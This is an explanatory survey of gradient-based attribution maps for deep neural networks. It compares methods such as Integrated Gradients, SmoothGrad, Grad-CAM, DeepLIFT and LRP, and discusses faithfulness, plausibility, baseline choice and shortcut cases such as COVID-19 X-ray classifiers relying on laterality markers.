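# How reliable are gradient-based attribution maps for explaining deep neural networks?

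## What an attribution map says and what it means for one to be right

A gradient-based attribution map is a set of scores for one output of a neural network at one input. Each score belongs to an input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a letter of DNA, or to a unit inside the network. It is meant to measure how much that feature or unit contributed to the output. The scores are computed from the network's derivatives. For images, people usually show the map as a heatmap laid over the picture.

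Attribution maps are appealing because a deep network may have millions of parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them why it labeled a particular chest X-ray "pneumonia". A map gives an answer at a glance, but that answer can fail in two separate ways. The map may highlight regions the network doesn't depend on, or it may correctly highlight the regions the network uses when what the network relies on there has no bearing on pneumonia.

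### Networks, training and test data

A network is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class it can predict. A final step called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that uses features such as age and pre-existing conditions to predict whether a patient in critical care will die. Training adjusts the function's parameters, over many examples with known answers, until the outputs come close to those answers.

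Developers care more about new cases than about those known answers, so they hold back part of the data and measure accuracy on it after training. Generalisation is how well a network predicts on data not used in its training. Overfitting is fitting peculiarities of the training data that do not hold for new data; *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023), a set of lecture notes, defines it as fitting the noise.

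*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates the idea with a polynomial. Suppose the training points lie on a straight line and the model is a polynomial of very high order. Many choices of coefficients fit every point exactly, but many of the resulting curves swing up and down between the points, so they predict new data badly. If the training also penalises coefficients more heavily for higher powers of x, the fit settles on the straight line, which has the smallest penalty. Wilson argues that flexibility does no harm as long as something in the training favours simple solutions. A network can even fit the noise in its training data with hardly any loss of accuracy on new data, which is called benign overfitting.

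### The input gradient

The input gradient is the list of partial derivatives of one logit with respect to each feature of a given input. Each derivative is the ratio of the change in the logit to a tiny change in that feature alone. The gradient measures local sensitivity, or how the logit would respond to small changes to that input.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the input gradient to make attribution maps for deep image classifiers. They took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest across the colour channels at each pixel, so the whole map needed only one backward pass through the network. The brightest pixels are those where the smallest change affects the score most. They expected such pixels to lie on the object, and to some extent they do. Combined with a colour-segmentation program, the maps located objects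 with a 46.4% error rate in a 2013 competition, although the network had been given no information about object locations. The winning entry, which had been given that information, reached 29.9%. However, the definition of a derivative does not guarantee that the most sensitive pixels will lie on the object.

The linear model S = 3x₁ − 2x₂ has the gradient (3, −2) at every input, so the gradient describes the function completely. It does not show how much each input contributed to a particular score. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 4, the two terms are 3 and −8, so x₂ contributed more even though the score is more sensitive to x₁. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, call the coefficients of such a model a global explanation and the products of coefficient and input a local one. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes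 by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) objects that a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so its gradient cannot show what matters in any one of them.

In a deep network the gradient changes from input to input, so Simonyan and colleagues treated the network as linear close to the given image. This is valid for small changes to the image, but the resulting map can mislead when it is read as a measure of how much each feature contributed to the output. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, give a one-input example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard component of networks, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is correctly zero, because a small change in x would not change the output. But lowering x to 0 reduces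 the output from 1 to 0, so the gradient gives a score of zero to the feature that produced the entire output.

### From map to network, and from network to world

Anyone who uses an attribution map to learn about X-rays or DNA makes two assumptions. The first is that the map correctly shows what the network depends on. How correctly it does this is called faithfulness, and the map of the flat function above is unfaithful if its scores are supposed to be contributions. The second assumption is that what the network depends on is related to the disease.

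An attribution map can accurately describe a model and still highlight an input that, by itself, contains no information about the target. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal to recover and d is a nuisance unrelated to it. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. If s is 2 and d is 5, the inputs are 7 and 5 and the output is 2. The gradient is (1, −1), so both inputs appear equally important. This accurately describes the model, since changing either input alone by one changes the output by one, but x₂ by itself contains no information about s.

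Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is associated with blood pressure but not with age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model will use age to correct the reading, and a map will then mark age as important. A physician who concludes that age is a sign of the disease would be wrong. Haufe and colleagues collect proofs that plain gradients and many other methods give non-zero scores to suppressors, and they treat this as a flaw in the methods. At least in the two-input case, it seems better to say that the map is right and the inference from it is wrong. Either way, they are right that faithfulness is not enough for many of the purposes people have in mind.

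### A faithful map that looks absurd

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way. Their main dataset took its 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital and its 408 positive images from journal figures and various websites. The networks did very well on held-out images from these sources, but their performance halved on images from hospitals in Spain.

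The attribution maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked the corners of the image, the diaphragm, and the laterality markers, which are small letters that show which side of the patient is which. Radiologists don't use these letters to diagnose lung infections, so a reader who saw only the map might well have decided that the method was broken.

The map was not wrong, at least about the markers, because the network did rely on them. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image and ran the network again. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, so changing a letter multiplied the negative image's odds by roughly a million. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size almost never had so large an effect. The style of the markers differed between the image sources, and the sources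 differed in diagnosis, so the marker predicted the label.

The swap makes the case convincing. By contrast, the maps in a later study, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, highlighted the lower lungs together with tubing, monitor wires and annotations. The study describes these as "possibly" shortcuts, and the maps alone cannot show whether they are.

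### A sensible map that is unfaithful

The opposite failure, a wrong map that looks right, is harder to notice because people have little reason to investigate it. Draelos and Carin show a picture that a network labels "potted plant". Grad-CAM, a popular method that averages gradients to make a coarse map of image regions, highlights only the plant. HiResCAM, their own method, skips the averaging and highlights other parts of the picture as well. For networks that end in a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM displays the terms that the network adds up to obtain the logit, so where the two maps disagree about such a network, Grad-CAM is wrong. In this example, it made the network appear to rely only on the plant when it also used other parts of the picture.

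Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) raise a more general worry in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one condition, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped predict the answer. In another, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal. Networks from the first condition relied on the watermark. Their AUROC (the chance that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer informative, while networks from the second condition stayed at about 0.89. Yet all five attribution methods gave watermarked areas about twice the average score for both groups of networks, and the training condition explained at most 3% of the variation in these scores.

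A highlighted watermark is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned to use it as a shortcut, though people have used maps as evidence of this. The maps may still be faithful, because a network may process a watermark to subtract it, just as x₁ − x₂ subtracts the nuisance, and a high score would then be correct.

### Plausibility

Plausibility is how well a map agrees with what people think the relevant features are. The potted-plant map is plausible and the laterality-marker map is not, which shows that plausibility differs from faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls confusing the two dangerous and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

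Networks can even be trained to produce plausible maps. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added cues that gave away the class, such as a coloured square in the corner. They trained networks with an added penalty on input gradients outside the clothing. This raised the share of the map's total score that fell on the clothing by as much as 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy with the cue scrambled by at most 1.6 points. Using the same clothing outlines to blank out everything else in the training images improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the plausibility of the maps less. Maps from networks trained without either method could score well on faithfulness because they marked the coloured square.

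### What follows for science

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even if a network predicted perfectly and its attribution map were perfectly faithful to the network, a scientist would still not have learned how the phenomenon being predicted works.

They argue that we check reliability by comparing the network's predictions with what actually happened, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the network. A claim about causes or mechanisms requires comparing the network's inner workings with those of the phenomenon, which neither check does.

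The COVID-19 networks are the mildest case, because testing at new hospitals exposed the problem. A harder case is a cue that holds in every hospital anyone can test. Oh and Jin suggest that the way staff position sick patients may come close to this. A network that uses positioning would then make the same predictions on all available data as one that uses pathology, so further validation could not tell them apart. An image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish them, but someone would have to know to look for such an image or create it. Even without a spurious cue, two networks can compute the same function by different internal routes, only one of which resembles the process in nature. Both will pass every test of prediction and have perfectly faithful explanations.

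The model x₁ − x₂ is a simple example of a similar point. In one case, x₂ is a nuisance that the model subtracts from x₁. In another, x₁ is money received, x₂ is money spent, and the target is what remains. The model is perfect in both cases and has the same gradient, so the gradient cannot show whether x₂ matters to the target, which is a fact about the world.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adapts the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that success on this scale is unlikely to be luck. It argues that as networks become better predictors, the explanations inside them become more likely to capture the true structure of the world. This may be right, but it requires a further premise, that the easiest way to predict well usually matches how nature works. The COVID-19 networks were an exception, since they predicted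 held-out images very well by using letters in the corner. How far the premise holds will vary from field to field, and it is the sort of outside premise that Oh and Jin say the scientist must supply.

They accept that maps can still be useful to science. A map of an opaque but reliable model can suggest how the phenomenon it models might work, if prior theory, independent evidence or a possible experiment gives the suggestion some basis, but it cannot establish how the phenomenon does work. They also accept that a model's reliability alone can justify trusting its predictions.

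### Who uses the maps

Model developers need the least from an attribution map. They want to know what the network uses so that they can remove useless inputs or catch a shortcut before release, and a faithful map is enough for this. A faithful map that highlights absurd features may be the most valuable to them, because it can reveal such a shortcut.

A clinician needs both links. Haufe and colleagues describe a radiologist who trusts a cancer diagnosis more after being told that it came from the patch of tissue they had already picked out. The radiologist is judging whether the map is plausible, and that judgement is useful only if the map is faithful.

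Genomics researchers typically want to learn about the cell. Oh and Jin list ChromBPNet as one scientific use. It is a family of networks that model how accessible stretches of DNA are, and its developers use it to find regulatory patterns in the sequence. A faithful map can identify the letters that drive such a prediction. To show that the cell's machinery also responds to those letters, researchers need evidence from outside the network, such as an experiment that changes the letters.

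Regulators ask a different question, such as whether a hiring model treats men and women unfairly. A non-zero score on sex may mean that the model exploits it, but as Haufe and colleagues point out, the score may also mean that the model uses sex to remove differences unrelated to the job. To tell which, the regulator has to know how sex relates to the other inputs and to job performance in the training data.

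## Computing a map: the main gradient methods and their settings

Simonyan and colleagues computed their maps with one backward pass, and the maps measured sensitivity. Most later methods are designed either to convert sensitivity into a measure of contribution or to make the map less noisy. Some multiply, average or add up the network's true derivatives. Others change the rules for passing a signal backwards through the network, so their scores are no longer derivatives of the function the network computes.

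True derivatives depend only on the function a network computes, so two networks that give the same output for every input have the same gradients with respect to the input, even if they compute that output differently. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this property implementation invariance. They argue that every attribution method should have it, because training can by chance produce different parameters for the same function.

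Two other properties that come up often are completeness and linearity. A method has completeness if its scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at a baseline, which is a reference input such as a black image. If a model sets a customer's insurance premium $300 above the baseline customer's, the scores should total 300. A method has linearity if the map for a weighted sum of networks is the same weighted sum of their maps. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of an ensemble, where several models vote. With linearity, the ensemble's map is the average of its members' maps, using the same weights as the vote. The plain gradient has linearity but not completeness, and taking absolute values destroys the linearity.

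### The gradient, and the gradient times the input

The plain gradient gives feature i the score ∂f/∂xᵢ. For images, the resulting maps tend to look like static.

Gradient times input gives each input the score xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. For a linear model, these scores are the terms the model adds up. For a nonlinear function, they usually don't sum to the output. For example, f = x₁x₂ outputs 6 at (2, 3). The gradient there is (3, 2), so the scores are (6, 6), which sum to 12. Each score makes sense by itself, because setting either input to zero would lower the output by 6, but adding them does not.

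Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes the map depend directly on the pixel values. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that if black is coded as 0, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted, even when the network relies on it. An edge in the photograph can also create an edge in the map where the gradient has none, so some of the sharpness people like in these maps may come from the photograph.

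### Integrated Gradients

The function that rises and then goes flat, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), defeats both methods at x = 2, since multiplying its zero gradient by the input still gives 0. This problem is known as saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues deal with it by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x, along a straight line:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

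The method averages the derivative along the line and multiplies the average by the feature's change from baseline to input. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the line passes through the points 2α. The derivative is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so its average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

Over any very short step, the change in the output equals the sum, over features, of each derivative times the change in that feature. Adding up all the steps gives the total change in the output, so Integrated Gradients has completeness for any function that is smooth enough, including networks built from ReLUs.

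A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) writes it as

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/m × Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m.

With m = 1 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients is the same as gradient times input. For the saturating function at x = 2, one step gives an attribution of 0, five steps give 0.8 and twenty-five give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues give 20 to 300 as the usual number of steps, and each step needs its own gradient computation.

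### The baseline

The function x₁x₂ shows how much the scores can depend on the baseline. The input is again (2, 3) and the output is 6. With a baseline of (0, 0), the points on the path are (2α, 3α). The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages 1.5 along the path, so the score for x₁ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, which averages 1, so the score for x₂ is 3 × 1 = 3. With a baseline of (0, 3), only x₁ changes along the path. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 3 throughout, so x₁ gets 2 × 3 = 6, and x₂ gets 0 because it doesn't change.

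Both maps, (3, 3) and (6, 0), are complete, since the output is 0 at either baseline. They differ because both features are absent in the first baseline and only x₁ is absent in the second. Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through a similar example in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and conclude that neither answer is an error. They also cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee showing that, in practice, switching from a zero baseline to an average-input baseline can change the sign of most features' scores for the same model and input.

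Researchers disagree about the right baseline for images. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input whose score is near zero, so that the map can be read as dividing up the output itself, and they suggest a black image. Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred copy or the average image. Their objection seems sound where dark regions matter, because a pixel that already equals the baseline does not change between baseline and input, and so must score 0. But a large, even patch hardly changes when blurred, so it will also score close to 0 with a blurred baseline.

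Expected gradients avoids relying on one baseline by drawing many from the training data and averaging the results. The score is the mean of

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

over random baselines x′ and random positions α between 0 and 1. If the two baselines for x₁x₂ were equally likely, the scores would be (4.5, 1.5). They add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. In practice one draws a limited sample, which adds random error, and the map still depends on which examples the sample comes from.

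### Is Integrated Gradients the only reasonable choice?

People sometimes defend Integrated Gradients as the only method that meets certain mathematical requirements, and Sundararajan and colleagues give a result of this kind. They use a theorem from the economics of cost sharing. It implies that a method must integrate gradients along a path, or average over several paths, if it is to satisfy completeness, linearity and implementation invariance and give zero to any feature that the function ignores. If the method must also use a single path and treat interchangeable features alike, the path has to be the straight line that Integrated Gradients uses.

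The weak point is the use of a single path. Sundararajan and colleagues also discuss switching the features from baseline to input one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the results. This gives the Shapley value, a rule for dividing credit among the players in a game. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path. The Shapley value gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results somewhat subjective, which seems right. The theorem narrows the choice of methods, but a user still has to decide what counts as a fair division of credit.

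Another practical concern is that the straight line passes through points where training does little to constrain the network's derivatives. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a dim photograph, and averaging two patients' records may produce a combination of values that no patient could have. The derivatives at these points count as much in the average as those anywhere else on the line.

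### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results:

SGᵢ(x) = (1/n) × Σ ∂f(x + noise)/∂xᵢ, over n copies.

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues proposed the method because a network's derivatives can change sharply between images that look identical to a person, so an average over nearby images may be more informative than the derivative at a single image. Sarpong and Commey show that the average of signed gradients estimates the true gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over the noise.

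SmoothGrad does not satisfy completeness, and it does little to correct saturation unless the noise is large. For the saturating function at x = 2, the derivative is nonzero only for noisy copies that fall below 1. If inputs range from 0 to 2 and σ is 20% of that range, about 0.6% of copies do, so the score is about 0.006.

The evidence in the original paper is visual. Smilkov and colleagues looked through 200 images and found the smoothed maps more coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, and better at separating two objects in the same picture. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth to measure against. They showed that smoothing makes maps look more plausible, which does not necessarily make them more faithful.

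### Grad-CAM

An image network usually ends its convolutional part with a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each recording where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (2016) works on these grids instead of on pixels. It first takes the derivative of the class's logit with respect to every cell of feature map Aᵏ and averages them into a single weight αₖ. It then computes

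map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. The ReLU removes regions that count against the class.

Grad-CAM uses true derivatives, taken with respect to an internal layer, where the backward pass can stop. The map is coarse, sometimes only 7 × 7 cells, and its scores don't add up to the logit. Averaging the derivatives is a more serious problem, because it can cancel opposite effects. Suppose a pattern has an activation of 1 in two cells, with derivatives of +1 and −1. The average is 0, so the pattern vanishes from the map, although it raises the logit in one cell and lowers it in the other. HiResCAM, which exposed the unfaithful potted-plant map, keeps both effects by multiplying each cell's activation by that cell's own derivative.

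### Guided backpropagation

In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU lets the returning signal through only if its own input was positive on the forward pass. The deconvolutional network, an early visualisation method, ignores the forward pass and blocks negative returning signals. Guided backpropagation, as Nielsen and colleagues describe it, applies both rules.

Guided backpropagation produces sharp maps, but they are not gradients of the network. For example, f = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) equals x₁ − x₂ for positive inputs, so the model subtracts a nuisance, x₂, from x₁. At (7, 5), its gradient is (1, −1). The gradient arriving at the second ReLU during backpropagation is −1, so guided backpropagation blocks it and gives (1, 0). Many users would like this map because it shows only the feature that carries the signal, but it hides the network's use of x₂.

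Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation often failed on images with a uniform background and was the worst of the methods they compared at telling two classes apart. It also fails a basic test, since replacing the network's weights with random numbers barely changes the maps.

### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which runs the network on both the input and a reference input and compares the activations. Its Rescale rule gives each ReLU a multiplier equal to the change in its output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. DeepLIFT multiplies these backwards through the network, much as backpropagation multiplies derivatives.

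For the saturating function at x = 2 with a reference of 0, the input to the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is −1 / −2 = ½. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1. Integrated Gradients gives the same score, but the Rescale rule needs only one backward pass. The Rescale rule is equivalent to gradient times input only in special cases, although Nielsen and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. Here, Rescale gives 1 and gradient times input gives 0. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately at each nonlinearity, so it can detect effects that would otherwise cancel.

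The price is implementation invariance. Consider these two small networks:

ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂)

The two networks compute the same function whenever x₂ is not negative. At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), both outputs rise from 0 to 1. In the first network, the ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1, so the multiplier is ½ and the scores are (1.5, −0.5). In the second, the outer ReLU's input goes from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1 and the scores are (2, −1). Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. All of these maps are complete, so checking their totals would not reveal the difference in scores.

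Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output value and shares it out, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed. If unit j has activation aⱼ and feeds unit k through the weight wⱼₖ, it receives

Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼwⱼₖ / (ε + Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ)] × Rₖ

where Rₖ is the amount unit k has to pass down. The small number ε prevents division by something close to zero. For 3x₁ − 2x₂ at (1, 4) the output is −5, and with ε near zero LRP returns 3 and −8. Apart from what ε and any constant terms absorb, the total stays the same from layer to layer.

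In a ReLU network without constant terms, LRP with a very small ε gives the same map as gradient times input. With a larger ε, weak and conflicting contributions disappear and the map becomes sparser, so a map may look clean because of the setting. Practitioners also use different rules at different depths, which leaves much to their judgement. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) agrees with Sundararajan and colleagues that neither DeepLIFT nor LRP is implementation invariant.

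| Method | Derivatives | Passes through the network | Do scores add up to the change in output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | True | 1 | No |
| Gradient times input | True | 1 | Only for linear functions |
| Integrated Gradients | True | 20 to 300 | Yes |
| Expected gradients | True | 1 per random draw | Yes, on average over baselines |
| SmoothGrad | True, at nearby inputs | 1 per noisy copy, often 50 | No |
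| Grad-CAM | True, for an internal layer | 1 | No |
| Guided backpropagation | Altered | 1 | No |
| DeepLIFT | Altered | 1, plus a forward pass for the reference | Yes |
| LRP | Altered | 1 | To the output itself, less what ε and constants absorb |

### The settings a user has to choose

After choosing a method, the user must also choose which output to differentiate, and the logit and the probability can give very different maps. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the two logits. At p = 0.999 this factor is about 0.001, so a very confident prediction gets a nearly blank map unless the software rescales it. A feature that raises both logits equally gets a score of zero if the user differentiates the probability, but not if they differentiate the logit.

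For Integrated Gradients, completeness gives a quick check on the number of steps. If the scores add up to less than the change in the output, such as 0.8 instead of 1, the calculation needs more steps. A match shows only that the approximation has converged. It isn't evidence that the baseline is a good choice, since scores of (3, 3) and (6, 0) both pass the check.

SmoothGrad requires the user to choose a noise level and a number of noisy copies. Smilkov and colleagues suggest a noise level of 10–20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that the noise pushes some values outside the valid range, where the gradients add noise of their own. It puts the probability of this as high as 12.6%. For a pixel that is already fully black or white, the probability is one half.

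In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) measured how much such settings matter. They used two ordinary image networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and an adversarially trained version of each, which was trained on images altered slightly to cause errors. On 1,735 images that all four networks classified correctly, they compared SmoothGrad maps made from 50 copies with maps made from 100 to 800. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.64 for GoogLeNet and 0.79 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.96 and 0.98 for the adversarially trained versions.

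So 50 copies may be enough for viewing a map, but they are too few for using the scores of individual pixels. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so going from 50 to 800 cuts it to a quarter. Changing the number of copies also affected how well the maps located the object. For GoogLeNet, the error on a single image had an average standard deviation of 0.14, around a mean of 0.27. Bansal and colleagues note that averages over a whole dataset hide this variation, so a good published average doesn't guarantee that a single map is reliable. Changing the noise level also had a large effect, again mostly for the ordinary networks.

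They also found that smoothing makes the maps of different networks look more alike. As the number of copies rose, the SmoothGrad map of the ordinary ResNet-50 became up to about 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradient of the adversarially trained one. With guided backpropagation on the ordinary network, the similarity was 0.377, compared with 0.239 between the two plain gradients. Someone who compared only the smoothed maps could therefore conclude that two quite different networks work in the same way. The smoothed maps could still be correct, because both networks may well rely on the same broad regions.

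The choice between signed and absolute scores depends on the data. Smilkov and colleagues observe that in a set of handwritten digits, where the strokes are always white, a positive gradient means evidence for the class. In ordinary photographs, a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, and they got clearer pictures with absolute values. Taking absolute values before averaging SmoothGrad's noisy copies can also give a different result from taking them afterward. If a pixel's gradient is +1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0 and the average of absolute values is 1. Smilkov and colleagues define SmoothGrad with signed gradients, while Sarpong and Commey print a formula with absolute ones, so readers can't tell from the name alone which version somebody ran.

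The colour scale must also be chosen, because a few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest and, without a cap, can leave the map almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues capped the scores at the 99th percentile.

A user can also filter the finished map instead of averaging over noisy copies. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) traced much of the fine-grained noise in gradient maps to the steps where a network shrinks its feature maps. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block, so the gradient goes back to that one position and leaves a checkerboard pattern. The pattern appeared in an untrained network too, and replacing max-pooling with averaging greatly reduced it. Their method removes high spatial frequencies from the map, and it improved every gradient method they tried on three types of network.

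Two things limit what we can conclude from this result. First, they chose the cut-off on training images to maximise a faithfulness score, based on inserting and deleting pixels in the order given by the map, and then judged the result with the same kind of score. Second, the checkerboard is part of the network's true derivative, so a filtered map measures sensitivity to single pixels less exactly. However, they found that the filtered gradient predicts the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as the original, which suggests that filtering removes little of importance.

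### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token isn't a number, so users can't take a derivative with respect to it. But the network converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Users compute the gradient or Integrated Gradients for the embedding, then add up the scores within each token. For Integrated Gradients, the baseline is often an all-zero embedding. Users can also compute the same derivatives for units inside the network.

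Two other methods are specific to transformers. Each layer of a transformer uses attention weights to set how much each token draws on every other. Attention rollout, which uses no gradients, averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix to account for information that passes through the layer unchanged, then multiplies the results across layers. Very different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction, so the weights alone are not enough to determine what the prediction depended on. The other method extends LRP to the attention layers and the layers between them, and keeps the total relevance constant.

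Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models largely an open problem. A model that writes a paragraph has no single output to differentiate, and the feature of interest might be a token, a sentence or a retrieved document. Hundreds of gradient evaluations also take a lot of compute for models of that size.

For models that combine images and text, methods that don't use gradients now get the best scores. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) search for the small set of image regions that best supports an answer, by masking regions and rerunning the model. They argue that gradients through the image-processing part are unreliable for such models, because the answer depends on how the image and text interact. Some of the method's lead on insertion and deletion tests arises because the search optimises nearly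 the same quantity that the tests measure. Their correction results are stronger evidence. Using the selected regions to alter the image corrected 94% and 96% of the wrong answers they tested on two models. Each map requires many runs of the model, whereas a gradient requires one.

### What to report with a map

Sarpong and Commey reviewed 105 works and sorted the methods by the assumptions they build in. They identify five: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, the way of altering inputs, and the rule for sharing out a quantity between layers. No method, they argue, is free of such assumptions, so a map means little without them. They propose that anyone who publishes one should state:

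1. the model, how it was trained, and the exact output explained
2. what counts as a feature, and any rescaling, clipping or smoothing before display
3. the baseline or set of baselines
4. how the method represents a missing feature
5. the path or sampling scheme
6. which properties, such as completeness, the method has and lacks
7. the number of steps or samples, the random seeds and the remaining error
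8. the result of a test with randomised weights or labels
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known failures that could affect this case

Their sample report for Integrated Gradients takes only a few lines to list a ResNet-50 network, the logit of the predicted class, single pixels, a baseline blurred over 30 pixels, and 200 steps, with an error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps. Most published maps could meet this standard with little work, though it is two researchers' proposal and has not been generally agreed. The survey also needs to be read with some care, because one of its tables lists DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as having implementation invariance, which the pair of small networks at (3, 1) rules out.

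The list is most useful when two maps disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods, in which the median rank correlation between maps of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both maps explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing the baselines and the treatment of missing features, and then estimating the numerical error in each map. A disagreement is a conflict between the methods only if it remains after these checks.

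## Deciding what question the map must answer

The question "Which features matter?" has no definite answer until someone defines "matter". For the function that rises to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at x = 2 is 0, which correctly shows that a slight change in x would not change the output. Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 1, which is correctly how far the output would fall if x went back to 0. Someone who asks only whether x matters can accept either score, and no observation could show that they chose the wrong one.

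A better question leads to a prediction about the network that could turn out to be false. For example, it might predict that raising a feature slightly will raise the score, or that the network does not use a certain cue, which implies that changing the cue will not change the output.

### Predictions that could fail

Morcos and Leavitt, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that people who study neural networks rely too much on intuition. A heatmap that highlights a cat's ears immediately suggests that the network recognises cats by their ears, and a vivid picture gives a feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. They want researchers to use intuition to form hypotheses and then test them.

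Their worked example is about neurons that respond to particular features, such as curves. The claim that these neurons are "the foundation" of a network is too vague to test. The claim that they exist is testable but weak, since they could exist without doing anything useful. A better hypothesis is that disabling them will lower test accuracy. An even better one is that disabling curve neurons will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. This hypothesis is paired with a rival prediction for the case where the network spreads the same information over many neurons.

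Claims based on attribution maps can be strengthened in the same way, by turning them into predictions about the network that could fail. For example, the vague claim that "the network looks at the laterality marker" can become "swapping the marker will change the predicted odds of COVID-19." If the marker had been just a sharp-edged object that the map highlighted but the network ignored, DeGrave and colleagues would have found that swapping it changed the odds no more than swapping random patches.

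If maps carry information about how a network behaves, seeing them should help people predict its behaviour. Morcos and Leavitt cite two studies that tested this. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about pictures. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that maps helped people only slightly to predict a network's output for new images.

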